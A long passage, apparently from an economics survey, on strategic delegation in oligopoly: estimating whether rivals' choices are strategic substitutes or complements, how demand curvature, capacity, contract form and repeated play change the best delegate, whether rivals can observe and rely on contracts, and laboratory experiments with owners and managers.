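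Sundaram and colleagues found that share prices responded better to announcements of research spending by firms with lower scores on the measure, which indicate competition closer to strategic substitutes. Chen, Ho and colleagues, in *How Does Strategic Competition Affect Firm Values?*, also found that investors welcomed new products more when firms' scores indicated substitutes. Both results fit the theory, since an aggressive move is worth more if rivals back off.

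But the measure has the same simultaneity problem as the regression. Suppose demand in the quantity market grows steadily, so that the price is 80 minus total output in the first year, then 100, 120 and 140 minus total output in the next three. Each firm's extra profit per extra dollar of sales rises from 0.70 to 0.75 to 0.79, while the yearly growth in its rival's sales rises from 444 to 533 to 622. The correlation is almost 1, so the measure classifies these firms as competing in complements, although their outputs are substitutes. If demand only moved up and down around a fixed level, the correlation would tend towards zero, and its sign in a short run of data would be random. The share-price results may therefore reflect some other difference between the two groups of firms.

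Share prices are better evidence on whether a move is tough or soft. Chen, Ho and Ik (2005), in *The Wealth Effect of New Product Introductions on Industry Rivals*, studied 863 product announcements in 60 American industries and found that rivals' shares fell slightly on average, so investors generally expected new products to hurt rivals. Some new products help rivals, though. When Kodak began selling instant cameras, the market grew by 37 per cent, and Polaroid benefited too. But a fall in a rival's share price does not show whether the rival will respond by launching more products or fewer.

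### Research spending

With research, even the effect on the principal's payoff can be positive or negative. The principal may lose customers because of a rival's discoveries, but may also learn from those discoveries. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates the two effects by using one measure of how close firms are in technology and another of how close they are in the products they sell. For example, a maker of camera lenses and a maker of microscopes can use the same optical research without competing for customers.

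Bloom and colleagues use tax changes as the instrument. If one American state makes research cheaper, firms doing research there have a reason to spend more, while a competitor elsewhere faces the same costs as before. The instrument is invalid if the state changed its taxes because of a boom that also affected the competitor. They find that the benefits of shared knowledge outweigh the harm to competitors, and that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

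That result concerns payoffs and does not determine whether a firm does more research when its rival does. In the article's supplement, Bloom and colleagues allow research by firms selling similar products to be either a strategic substitute or a strategic complement. An analyst also has to separate this strategic reaction from learning. A firm may spend more on research after its rival does because the rival's discoveries have made the firm's own research more productive, rather than because it wants to keep up.

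### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to enter a market or run an advertisement at a given minute. de Paula and Tang (2012), in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*, show how to find the sign of the reaction for such choices without assuming a formula for payoffs. They assume that each player has private reasons for its choice, and that these reasons are unrelated across players once the analyst accounts for publicly known conditions.

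If every market were in the same equilibrium, the players' choices would then be uncorrelated. But some games have several equilibria. Suppose that two radio stations in each town each run advertisements at five to the hour with a probability of 0.8 in half of all towns and 0.2 in the other half. Each station advertises at that time in half of all cases, so if their choices were unrelated, both would do so in 25 per cent of cases. Instead, both do so in 34 per cent (the average of 0.8² and 0.2²), which shows that each station is more inclined to advertise when the other does. If one station chose 0.8 wherever the other chose 0.2, both would advertise at that time in only 16 per cent of cases, and the decisions would be substitutes.

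In a 2011 working paper, de Paula and Tang apply the test to 26,152 such cases from American radio in 2001, each covering the three largest music stations in a market. Stations may want to air ads at the same time, so that listeners can't avoid them by changing station, or at different times, so that listeners don't turn the radio off. De Paula and Tang found a positive effect between 4 and 6 p.m., when many people are driving, and mainly in the smallest markets. They found no clear correlation at noon or at 9 p.m., so they drew no conclusion about the sign of the effect at those hours.

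The weak point is the assumption about private reasons. If something about a town that the analyst can't see made five to the hour convenient for every station there, the stations' choices would be correlated even without a strategic motive. De Paula and Tang also compared the stations' choices on different days and still found the rush-hour result. This comparison addresses the effect of a surprise on a single day, but not that of a lasting local habit.

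If the data contain only one equilibrium, the analyst again needs a variable that affects only one player, such as labour costs at a competitor's site.

With many firms and products, there are too many possible equilibria to calculate. Fan and Yang (2024), in *Estimating Discrete Games with Many Firms and Many Decisions*, avoid the calculation by putting bounds on the probability of each decision. For example, suppose a new beer would earn 12 if a rival stayed out and 5 if the rival entered. The brewer will launch the beer whatever the rival does if launching costs less than 5, and will never launch it if launching costs more than 12. The probability of a launch therefore lies between the probability that the cost is below 5 and the probability that it is below 12. Fan and Yang use such bounds to simulate a merger in California's craft beer market and find that the merger leads other firms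 to enter.

### Choosing a method

An analyst should first establish what the firms commit to, such as prices, outputs or research budgets, because the same data can otherwise support opposite advice. The method then depends on what data are available.

| Data available | Method | Result that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or outputs, and a cost change that affects only some firms | Divide the rival's response by the change that caused it | A response to a cost that the rival shares |
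| Prices and sales, but no such cost change | Estimate demand with several formulas | A sign that the formula guarantees |
| Research spending and local tax changes | Use the tax changes as the instrument | Extra research that comes from learning |
| Yes-or-no choices in many similar markets | Test whether choices are correlated | A correlation due to unseen local conditions |
| Company accounts only | None of these methods is reliable | A positive correlation in a growing market |

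The analyst should report that the sign of the slope is unknown if nothing in the data moves one firm without directly affecting the other, if the margin of error includes slopes of both signs that are large enough to matter, or if equally reasonable instruments or demand formulas give opposite signs. A delegate with different goals might then help or do harm, whereas such a delegate would bring no strategic gain if the slope were precisely zero. As with the export subsidy, a principal who is unsure of the sign should keep a delegate who shares the principal's goals, or change the delegate's goals only slightly.

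## When a change of assumptions reverses the answer

Firms should usually, but not always, appoint a tougher manager when they choose outputs and a softer one when they choose prices. The running examples assume linear demand, a single round of competition and, mostly, a bonus based on sales. Changing any of these assumptions can change how far the delegate's goals should differ from the principal's, and sometimes whether the delegate should be tougher or softer.

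### Demand that flattens as output grows

Firm two gains P + q₂P′ − c from selling another unit, where P is the price and c the unit cost. When firm one adds a unit, that gain changes by P′ + q₂P″, the sum that must be negative for firm two's reaction curve to slope down. P′, the change in the price, is always negative. But if demand flattens as output grows, P″ is positive, and another unit from firm two now does less damage to the price. Outputs are strategic complements for firm two when this benefit outweighs the lower price, which happens if

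firm two's market share × curvature > 1,

where Q is total output and curvature means −Q × P″/P′, which is zero for straight-line demand.

Now suppose that customers spend 5,000 in total whatever the price, so that the price is 5,000 divided by total output. This *unit-elastic* demand has a curvature of 2, so a firm with more than half the market wants to expand when its rival does, while a firm with less than half wants to contract. If a unit costs firm one 20 and firm two 30, the price is 50, firm one makes 60 units and firm two makes 40. If firm two made 44 units, firm one would want to raise its output to 60.9. If firm one made 66, firm two would want to cut its output to 38.9.

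The two owners therefore need opposite kinds of manager. Firm one's rival backs off when firm one competes harder, so firm one's owner does best with an incentive weight of 0.5, which raises profit from 1,800 to 1,875. Firm two's rival matches firm two's aggression or restraint, so firm two's owner does best with a weight of 1.33, which discourages sales and raises profit from 800 to 833. Each figure assumes that the other owner pays its manager on profit alone.

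The constant-elasticity example from *Multimarket Oligopoly* also depends on market share. If a 1 per cent rise in price always cuts sales by 2 per cent, a firm needs more than two thirds of the market before it responds to a rival's increase in output by raising its own. For ten identical firms to respond this way, the same price rise would have to cut sales by between 0.10 and 0.11 per cent, and below that range there is no equilibrium. Outputs can therefore be strategic complements mainly for dominant firms.

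Prices can be strategic substitutes too. Suppose a village shop has 50 local customers who will pay up to 10 for an item that costs the shop 1, and 50 tourists who buy wherever it is cheaper. If the supermarket charges 4, the shop earns most by charging 10 and selling only to the locals. If the supermarket raises its price to 6, the shop earns more by cutting its price to just under 6 and selling to everyone.

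Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore (2013), in *Oligopoly Intermediation, Relative Rivalry, and the Mode of Competition*, find another cause of the same reversal. They study merchants who compete for both supplies and customers, as two grain dealers might. A dealer who offers farmers more takes grain away from the other dealer, which tends to raise the other's selling price. But the first dealer then has more grain to sell, which tends to lower the other's selling price. The dealers' prices are complements when competition is equally strong in both markets and substitutes when it is much stronger in one of them. A principal's best contract changes from a tax on the dealer's purchases when prices are complements to a subsidy when they are substitutes.

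### Firms that build capacity and then set prices

Many firms choose a quantity and a price at different times. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, model two firms that sell identical products. The firms first build capacity, then see each other's capacity and set prices. Although they compete on price, the result is the same as if they had chosen quantities.

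In the quantity market, suppose capacity costs 20 a unit and production costs nothing more. If each firm has built 26.7 units, both charge 46.7, the price at which they just sell out. Neither gains by charging less, because it has nothing more to sell. If firm one charged 50, it would sell 23.3 units and its revenue would fall from 1,244 to 1,167. Both firms can foresee that they will charge the price at which their combined capacity just sells out, so choosing capacity is like choosing output. If they could instead produce any amount after taking orders, competition would push the price down to 20.

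The best choice of manager then depends on the manager's job. The owner should appoint a tough manager to decide how much to build, because the rival will respond by building less. The manager who later sets prices should maximise profit, since a rival that has already sold out cannot help firm one by charging more.

The result depends on who buys from the cheaper firm when it cannot serve everyone. Kreps and Scheinkman assume that the customers willing to pay the most do, and they warn that this assumption matters. If the cheaper firm served customers at random instead, firm one could charge 50, sell 25 units and raise its revenue to 1,250, so both firms charging 46.7 would no longer be an equilibrium. They also assume that the demand curve is straight or gets steeper as output grows, which rules out complements in outputs.

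Kreps and Scheinkman call it "witless to argue in the abstract" whether the price model or the quantity model is correct. Fudenberg and Tirole give a similar warning about their own animal names, noting that "price competition" and "quantity competition" are reduced forms, shorthand for a longer process that determines both prices and outputs. Capacity limits are also a matter of degree, as in Maggi's trade model. An electricity generator with no spare capacity is close to the quantity model, while a software company that can serve another customer at almost no cost is close to the price model.

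### Choosing whether to fix a price or a quantity

Firms can sometimes choose whether to compete on price or on quantity. *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly* (Singh and Vives, 1984) models two firms that each make a binding commitment to customers, either to sell at a fixed price or to supply a fixed quantity. Whichever commitment the other firm makes, each firm does better to fix its quantity if the products are substitutes, like two brands of coffee, and its price if customers use the products together, like printers and ink.

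The table shows firm one's profit, then firm two's, with the customers and costs of the price market.

| | Firm two fixes its price | Firm two fixes its quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Firm one fixes its price | 1,422 and 1,422 | 1,420 and 1,534 |
| Firm one fixes its quantity | 1,534 and 1,420 | 1,536 and 1,536 |

When firm two fixes its price, firm one gains about 112 by fixing its quantity, far more than the 7 it could gain by softening its manager. If firm one's price is fixed, firm two gains two sales for each 1 it cuts from its own price. If firm one's quantity is fixed, firm one must also lower its price to sell that quantity, so firm two gains only one and a half sales. Firm two therefore has less reason to cut its price.

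This ranking is less reliable when there are more than two firms. Häckner (2000), in *A Note on Price and Quantity Competition in Differentiated Oligopolies*, finds that firms with high-quality products may then earn more under price competition than under quantity competition, even when the products are substitutes.

The commitment also has to come first. In *Price Competition vs. Quantity Competition* (1985), a working paper by Paul Klemperer and Margaret Meyer, the firms simultaneously choose whether to fix price or quantity and at what level. Firm one takes firm two's choice as given, so it can reach the same combination of price and sales by fixing either. If demand is certain, it is indifferent between them, and all four cells of the table can be equilibria. Uncertainty about demand makes one preferable. For example, a firm whose costs rise steeply with output has a reason to fix its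 quantity, so that a surge in orders does not force it into expensive production.

### Schedules instead of fixed numbers

A firm can also commit to a rule, such as "offer more when the price is higher". Klemperer and Meyer (1989), in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*, study firms that choose a schedule of how much to offer at each price before they know how strong demand will be. Such a schedule lets a firm adapt to demand better than a fixed price or quantity does. They suggest that a firm can commit to a schedule through its size, culture, decision rules and staff pay, so choosing a delegate can amount to choosing a schedule.

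Suppose the price in the quantity market is an uncertain number, 100 on average, minus total output, and each further unit costs a firm 20 plus half the number of units it has already made. In the only equilibrium with straight-line schedules, each firm offers a number of units equal to the price minus 20. At average demand the price is 46.7, compared with 54.3 if the firms chose quantities and 36 if they expanded until the price just covered the cost of the last unit.

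In this market a sales bonus does not help the owner. If firm one's owner pays the manager 5 for each unit sold, the manager offers 5 more units at every price. But firm two's best schedule depends only on how many units firm one *adds* when the price rises by 1, and the bonus does not change that. Firm two sells less because the price is lower, but firm one's manager would have allowed for that without a bonus. So the bonus makes the manager produce too much, and the owner loses about 8 whatever demand turns out to be. To influence firm two's schedule, the owner would have to change how strongly the manager responds to the price.

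If demand were certain, only one point on each firm's schedule would matter, and the rest could take almost any shape. Klemperer and Meyer find an enormous number of equilibria in that case, so the theory gives little guidance. Their straight-line equilibria under uncertainty seem sound, because *Resolving the friction between Turnbull's (1983) and Klemperer-Meyer's (1989) Nash equilibria* (2026) traces a conflicting earlier result to a mathematical error.

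### Paying managers to beat their rivals, or to spare them

Unlike a sales bonus, a bonus that depends on the rival's profit changes the slope of the manager's reaction curve. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, study bonuses proportional to

own profit + θ × rival's profit,

where each owner chooses the weight θ. A negative θ rewards the manager for beating the rival, and a positive one rewards him for sparing it. They find that prices and outputs end up the same whether the managers set prices, set quantities or do one each.

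With the customers of the price market, both firms charge 50, sell 50 units and earn 1,500. If the managers set prices, each owner chooses a θ of ⅓. If they set outputs, each owner chooses −⅕. The managers' reaction curves are then

p₁ = 33.3 + p₂/3 and q₁ = 60 − q₂/5.

One curve slopes up and the other down, but they are the same line once we use the demand equations to turn the prices into outputs. The owners have led their managers to behave identically under both kinds of competition, and customers cannot tell from the prices which kind they face.

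| What the bonus rewards | Price and profit if managers set prices | Price and profit if managers set outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 46.7 and 1,422 | 52 and 1,536 |
| Profit and revenue | 49.1 and 1,481 | 49.5 and 1,489 |
| Own profit and rival's profit | 50 and 1,500 | 50 and 1,500 |

Sales bonuses narrow the price gap between the two kinds of competition from 5.3 to 0.4, and bonuses based on the rival's profit eliminate it.

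An owner still has to choose correctly between softening and toughening her manager, and Miller and Pazgal show that the right choice depends on what the *rival's* manager sets, not on what her own manager sets. She should soften her manager if the rival's manager sets a price and toughen him if the rival's manager sets a quantity. They also show that if owners can control both the position and the slope of the reaction curve, for example by putting separate weights on their own revenue and the rival's, almost any combination of prices and outputs can be an equilibrium.

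In *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, Delbono and Lambertini (2020) argue that competition authorities should look out for pay that rises with rivals' profits. They cite a 1999 study by Rajesh Aggarwal and Andrew Samwick, who found that American executives' pay tended to rise with rivals' profits across many industries. Delbono and Lambertini count chemicals, petroleum and machinery among the industries closer to quantity competition, where the theory predicts that pay falls when rivals' profits rise. They take this mismatch as a possible sign that firms use pay to soften competition. The mismatch is weak evidence of intent, because a boom can raise both rivals' profits and executives' bonuses.

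Kräkel (2005), in *Strategic delegation in oligopolistic tournaments*, shows that identical owners can choose opposite incentives when their managers compete in a tournament whose result depends partly on luck. Each owner bases its manager's pay on the usual mix of profit and sales, and in some equilibria one owner rewards sales while the other penalises them. If luck plays almost no part, the more aggressive firm's owner rewards sales alone to pre-empt the rival. Each owner's best contract therefore depends on which role the other has taken, and this cannot be predicted from market data alone.

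### Competing for many rounds

Firms that compete year after year can keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects that undercutting the other would start a price war. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Suppose that both firms in the price market charge 60 and earn 1,600 a year, and that if either undercuts, both return to 46.7 for good. The most profitable undercutting price is 50, which earns the firm 1,800 for one year and 1,422 in every later year. Undercutting therefore gains it 200 once and then loses it 178 a year, so a firm does better to stay at 60 if it values next year's profit at 53 per cent or more of this year's. The same threshold applies in the quantity market, where colluding firms make 20 units each.

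Repetition can therefore turn strategic substitutes into something like complements. In a single round, firm two produces less when firm one produces more. But if firm one's extra output ends tacit collusion, firm two raises its output from 20 units to 26.7 the next year. A tough manager who would help the owner in a single round could cost the owner a lot of money when the rounds repeat.

Collusion can also make the incentive weight less important. If both managers have a weight of 0.2 but collude in their own interests, each makes 24 units and each owner earns 768. The sales bonuses then cost each owner 32 compared with full collusion, whereas in a single round they cost each owner 199 compared with profit-only pay. Owners who are even slightly patient also don't need special contracts to soften price competition. By Delbono and Lambertini's formula, firms in the price market can sustain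 Miller and Pazgal's price of 50 if they value next year's profit at least 14 per cent as much as this year's.

How long a manager expects to stay may matter more than the mix of profit and sales in the bonus. A manager with an even chance of leaving each year will value next year's bonus at no more than half of this year's, which is slightly too little to sustain a price of 60. If everyone knows which round will be the last, nobody has a reason to keep prices high in that round, or therefore in the round before it, and so on back to the first. With no known last round, patient firms could settle on any price from 46.7 to 60, and the theory does not predict which.

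### What to check before choosing

A principal should start with the horizon, because a long one can override everything else in the table.

| What to check | Favours a tougher delegate | Favours a softer delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | One round, or a known end, with a rival that backs off | Open-ended rivalry in which aggression would start a price war |
| Timing | The rival fixes a quantity first and lets its price adjust | The rival fixes a price first and serves whoever comes |
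| Capacity | The rival cannot cheaply exceed what it has built | The rival can fill any order |
| Curvature, if firms choose outputs | Rival's market share × curvature is below 1 | Rival's market share × curvature is above 1 |
| Contract form | Reward sales, or put a negative weight on the rival's profit | Penalise sales, or put a positive weight on the rival's profit |

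## Whether rivals can see the instructions and expect them to last

A delegate with different goals helps a principal only by changing what the rival does, so the rival must know the delegate's instructions before it acts and expect the principal to keep them. The calculations so far have mostly assumed both conditions.

### How a secret contract unravels

In the quantity market, an owner acting alone did best to reward only revenue, earning 800 because firm two expected 40 units and cut back to 20. Now suppose firm two can't see the contract. It still expects 40 units and makes 20, whatever the contract rewards. The owner then does better to pay the manager on profit alone. That manager makes 30 units against firm two's 20, and the owner earns 900.

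Firm two can work this out, so it should not have expected 40. Any other expectation above 26.7 would fail in the same way, so both firms end up making 26.7 and the owner earns 711. A secret contract cannot influence firm two's output, so the owner's best secret weight on profit is 1 whatever firm two makes. In the price market, the same reasoning brings the price back to 46.7.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that secret contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged under two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz adds that these conditions typically fail. A provision that the principal includes only to share risk or motivate the agent may then also serve as a commitment. For example,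 if everyone knows that firm one cannot measure its costs and so has to pay its manager on revenue, firm two will expect it to produce 40 units, even without seeing the contract.

When both owners in the quantity market can choose unusual contracts, each earns 711 if the contracts are secret and 512 if they are visible. Fershtman and Judd point out that each owner nevertheless wants its own manager's incentives to be common knowledge. In the price market, visible contracts raise each owner's profit from 1,422 to 1,481. A law requiring firms to publish managers' incentives would therefore help customers in the quantity market and hurt them in the price market.

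### Unreliable reports

A rival may see the instructions imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Suppose firm one's owner orders the delegate to make either 40 units or 26.7, and firm two receives a report of the order that is right 99 times in 100. If firm two is certain that the order is 40, it will treat a report of 26.7 as an error and make 20 units anyway. The owner could then order 26.7 and earn 889 instead of 800, so firm two can't be certain of 40. If firm two is certain that the order is 26.7, it will dismiss a report of 40, and the owner has no reason to order 40. This second case is the only equilibrium in *pure strategies*, where nobody chooses at random.

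Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. With the same figures, there is an equilibrium in which the owner orders 40 units with 99 per cent probability and 26.7 otherwise. A report of 26.7 is then as likely to be wrong as right, so firm two is indifferent between making 20 units and 26.7. It makes 20 after about half of these reports and after every report of 40. This makes the owner indifferent between the two orders, and the owner earns 799. Even if one report in ten is wrong, the owner earns 782 in the corresponding equilibrium. Few owners choose at random, but the probabilities can also describe firm two's uncertainty about an owner it doesn't know well.

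In a third equilibrium, the owner orders 40 units only one time in a hundred and earns 712. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players settle on one equilibrium selects the one in which the owner earns 799. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that for any number of players and almost all payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when a little noise is added.

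Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran a similar two-choice game with students in Berlin, with 20 first movers at each level of noise. When 1 per cent of reports were wrong, the number of first movers who chose the leader's action rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. When 10 per cent were wrong, it rose from 7 to 14, the same fifth-round number as when second movers saw the choice perfectly. Bagwell's prediction therefore did badly once players had some experience. But the errors came from numbered chips that the students drew from an urn, whereas a firm that hears about a competitor's contract has to consider whether the competitor planted the report.

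### Occasional proof and costly checks

A rival that occasionally sees the true order is in a different position from one that always receives a slightly unreliable report. Suppose that firm two has a probability z of learning firm one's order for certain before it chooses, and otherwise learns nothing. The owner's equilibrium order is then

80/(3 − z) units.

With an even chance of discovery, the owner orders 32 units and earns 768, which captures almost two thirds of the gain from full visibility. With a one-in-ten chance, the owner orders 27.6 units and earns 723. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also find that the benefit of delegating depends on the probability that the rival observes it, on whether the game may be repeated, and on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions.

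Sometimes the rival must pay to see the instructions, for example by hiring someone to read a competitor's filings. If firm two is already sure that the order is 40, it won't pay to confirm it, and the owner then prefers to order 30. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that even a small cost of looking reduces payoffs to what they would be if the leader's action were invisible, whether firms compete on quantity or on price. Commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the second mover choose how accurate a signal to buy, and finds an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment. Theoretical results therefore differ on how much small imperfections matter, but a principal can avoid most of the problem by making the instructions free and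 easy to check.

The rival may also prefer not to see the manager's contract. In the quantity market, firm two earns 400 if it sees that firm one's manager maximizes revenue alone, and 711 if firm one knows that firm two can't see the contract. A firm facing a tough delegate therefore gains by making it hard for its rival to show it the contract. In the price market, firm two earns 1,473 if it sees that firm one has softened its manager and 1,422 if it can't, so it benefits from seeing the contract.

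### Secret instructions in a negotiation

Secret instructions can work when the rival moves first and the delegate then responds. In an example from Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002), one player proposes to keep either $5 or $1 out of $6, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A second player who acts for himself will accept $1, so the first player offers $1.

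Suppose the second player can hire a delegate and pay her only if she rejects the low offer of $1 or accepts the high offer of $5. The first player can see that he is dealing with a delegate but can't see her contract. Nobody would pay a delegate just to accept any offer, so he should conclude that she will refuse $1, and he should offer $5. Hiring her is worthwhile if her fee and the cost of the contract total less than $4.

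The second player has no reason to change this contract secretly. The first player offers $5, so the delegate never has to refuse anything, and telling her to accept any offer would gain the second player nothing. In the quantity market, by contrast, the tough manager's extra output costs the owner money every time. Koçkesen and Ok find that secret delegation never occurs in equilibrium in games with simultaneous moves and a single Nash equilibrium, such as the quantity market.

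Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game has another equilibrium, in which the second player hires nobody and the first player, on seeing a delegate, would assume the hiring was a mistake and still offer $1. They consider this implausible because people seldom hire someone by accident. Their argument seems fair for a lawyer hired for one negotiation, but less so for a company that always sends its lawyers.

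### When visible contracts allow too much

If contracts are visible and owners can write anything in them, the theory has the opposite problem of allowing too many outcomes. Suppose both owners in the quantity market order their delegates to make 20 units if the other delegate has the same order and 40 otherwise. Each delegate makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each owner earns 800, without any agreement between the owners. An owner who gives a different order faces a rival making 40 units and can earn at most 400.

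But orders of the same kind could support many other outcomes. If both orders set output at 32 units instead of 20, each owner would earn 512, which is still better than 400. If they set 24 units for firm one and 16 for firm two, the owners would earn 960 and 640, and again neither would gain by changing its order.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, prove that when everyone knows the contracts, every *Pareto-optimal* outcome, in which no player could gain without another losing, can become the unique equilibrium of a game played through delegates. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, which means that it does not rest on threats that a player would not carry out. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes such results as partial folk theorems for games played only once. (Folk theorems are results showing that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain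 many different outcomes.)

Orders that refer to each other are also harder to write than they look, because each delegate has to check an order that depends on her own. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* describes the idea of cooperating only with a fellow conditional cooperator as a widespread intuition, but does not assume it is correct.

Fershtman and Judd get a definite answer in their model of managers' pay because they let bonuses depend only on the firm's own profit and sales. They defend this restriction by arguing that a firm knows much less about a competitor's accounts than about its own, and that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profit might be illegal because it would so clearly help firms collude. The prediction that owners will appoint tough managers when firms compete on quantity therefore depends partly on what firms can learn about competitors' accounts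 and what competition law allows.

### Undoing the commitment afterwards

Koçkesen and Ok show that if the principal and delegate know the same things and can rewrite their contract at any time for free, delegation has no commitment power, whether or not the rival saw the original contract. In their bargaining example, the first player could offer $1 and wait for the second to tell his delegate to accept it. If rewriting the contract costs $1 or more, the second player gains nothing by rewriting it, so the first player should believe the threat to reject the offer.

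Whether the delegate is tough or soft, the owner has a reason to undo the contract once the rival has committed, but the consequences differ. For each market, the table uses the best contract for an owner who acts alone.

| | Tough manager, quantity market | Soft manager, price market |
|---|---|---|
| Firm one's profit if firm two believes the contract and it lasts | 800 | 1,429 |
| Firm one's profit if the owner undoes it after firm two has committed itself | 900 | 1,435 |
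| Firm two's profit if the contract lasts | 400 | 1,473 |
| Firm two's profit if the owner undoes it | 600 | 1,425 |
| Firm one's profit if the contract lasts but firm two never believed it | 611 | 1,416 |

Undoing the tough contract benefits both firms, so firm two won't object and may even encourage firm one to back down. Undoing the soft contract is closer to a betrayal, because firm one undercuts firm two after firm two has raised its price. Firm two would like to hold firm one to the soft contract and may retaliate in later rounds if it can't. If firm two doesn't believe the contract in the first place, a tough owner earns 100 less than under ordinary pay, while a soft owner earns about 6 less.

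In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study contracts that principals announce publicly but can always renegotiate in secret. The agents know things about themselves that the principals don't. Whether an announcement has any effect depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how the opponents' actions affect each principal directly, the same two facts that determine whether a delegate should be tougher or softer. A public announcement can therefore matter in some contests but not others, even if secret changes are equally easy in all of them. Koçkesen and Ok attribute the commitment that survives secret renegotiation to the agents' private information, which can also protect a debt contract from renegotiation.

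### Testing a real commitment

The first thing to check is what rivals can see. Claude and Tidball (2019), in *Managerial incentives and polluting inputs under imperfect competition*, say that financial disclosure rules usually make managers' incentives common knowledge, while Koçkesen and Ok say that in practice outsiders cannot see the contracts in most transactions. Disclosure rules may well reveal the pay of a listed company's chief executive but not that of a regional sales manager. Even a published list of bonus criteria may omit the weights, so rivals learn that a manager is tough but not how tough.

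Rivals may not need to know the exact instructions. If firm one visibly commits to making at least 30 units, for example by ordering materials it can't resell, firm two will make 25 and firm one will earn 750. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier find that a leader who can commit only to one of several adjoining ranges earns between the ordinary quantity-competition profit and the full leader's profit. With more complicated sets of options, the leader can earn less than both.

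The next check is whether the principal would lose more than it gained by changing the instructions. In the table, the gain is 100 for the tough owner and about 6 for the soft one. All losses count, including legal fees, delay, compensation for the delegate and damage to the principal's reputation. Sometimes a change is physically impossible, as in Koçkesen and Ok's example of negotiations behind closed doors, or for Schelling's house buyer, whose board could not meet for months.

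A third party can raise the cost of abandoning a commitment, provided it has its own reason to enforce it. For example, firm one might sign contracts to deliver 40 units and pay customers 20 for every unit it fails to deliver. Once firm two has settled on 20 units, firm one would no longer gain by cutting its output, and the customers would have good reason to collect the penalty. A friendly bank holding a deposit would enforce the commitment less reliably, because it might give the money back. Soft commitments are harder to enforce through a third party, since the party most eager to enforce them is the rival, and competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to keep prices high. The same checks apply to a pricing algorithm or a language model's written instructions.

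If a contract fails these checks, the owner can still choose a manager with a suitable character. Competitors often know who runs a firm even when they have never seen the contract, and the owner can't secretly change a manager's reputation for aggressive pricing as he could the terms of a contract. But the owner can still overrule or dismiss the manager, so competitors also need to believe that he won't.

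## What people do in laboratory markets

Laboratory experiments give strategic delegation a good chance to work, because every rival sees the delegate's contract and nobody can secretly change it. The experimenter also decides how the players' actions affect each other, so nobody has to estimate a reaction curve from market data. Most of these experiments test tough delegates under quantity competition, and very few test soft delegates.

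### Owners who turned down the sales bonus

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play the owners and managers of competing firms. The price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. Each owner chose between paying the manager on profit alone and adding a bonus of 12 per unit sold. Everyone saw both contracts, and each manager then chose to make 16, 20, 24 or 28 units.

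If both owners pay on profit alone, each manager should make 20 units and each owner should earn 400. If only one owner offers the bonus, its firm should make 28 units and the rival 16, and the owners should earn 448 and 256 respectively. If both offer it, each should earn 288. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both owners should offer the bonus.

Over 15 "years", owners offered the bonus in only 109 of 540 cases, or 20 per cent. The share was 18 per cent when the same two firms met throughout. When firms met a new rival each year, it was 27 per cent if managers chose output once and 16 per cent if they chose it four times. In the condition with four choices, no owner offered the bonus in the last five years.

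The managers' behaviour helps to explain this. When the same two firms met throughout and only one manager had a bonus, he made 24.3 units on average and his rival made 23, compared with the 18.7 or so the rival would have made if neither had a bonus. The rival responded to a tougher opponent by producing more, as if outputs were strategic complements, although his own pay gave him a reason to produce less. An owner who was the only one to offer the bonus earned 293 on average, compared with roughly 420 when neither owner offered it. Huck and colleagues find that profit-only pay earned an owner more in all three versions of the experiment, whichever contract the other owner chose, so the owners may simply have learned that it was more profitable.

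Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their rivals. A manager who cut back to 16 units against a rival making 28, as the theory predicts, would have earned about half as much as that rival. Refusing to cut back also cost little. Against a rival making 24 units, making 24 instead of 20 cost a manager about 5 pfennigs and the rival about three times as much. Huck and colleagues think the theory might do better if the firms had different costs, since some inequality would then be unavoidable.

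### A wider choice of contracts

Barreda-Tarrazona, Georgantzis and colleagues (2016), in *Endogenous managerial compensation contracts in experimental quantity-setting duopolies*, gave owners many more options. Owners could reward a mix of profit and revenue, or profit minus a share of the rival's profit, and they chose the weights. The experiment ran for 50 rounds with 144 students in Castellón, Spain, and each firm's rival changed at random between rounds. The market was the running example's quantity market with prices, costs and outputs multiplied by ten, so the figures here are scaled back to match that example.

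In theory, both owners should choose the contract based on the rival's profit and subtract a third of that profit. Each firm would then make 30 units and its owner would earn 600, compared with 512 under revenue bonuses. Owners chose this type of contract 72 per cent of the time, and the share rose from below 40 per cent in the first round to nearly 90 per cent in the last. Only about 5 per cent of all contracts rewarded profit alone.

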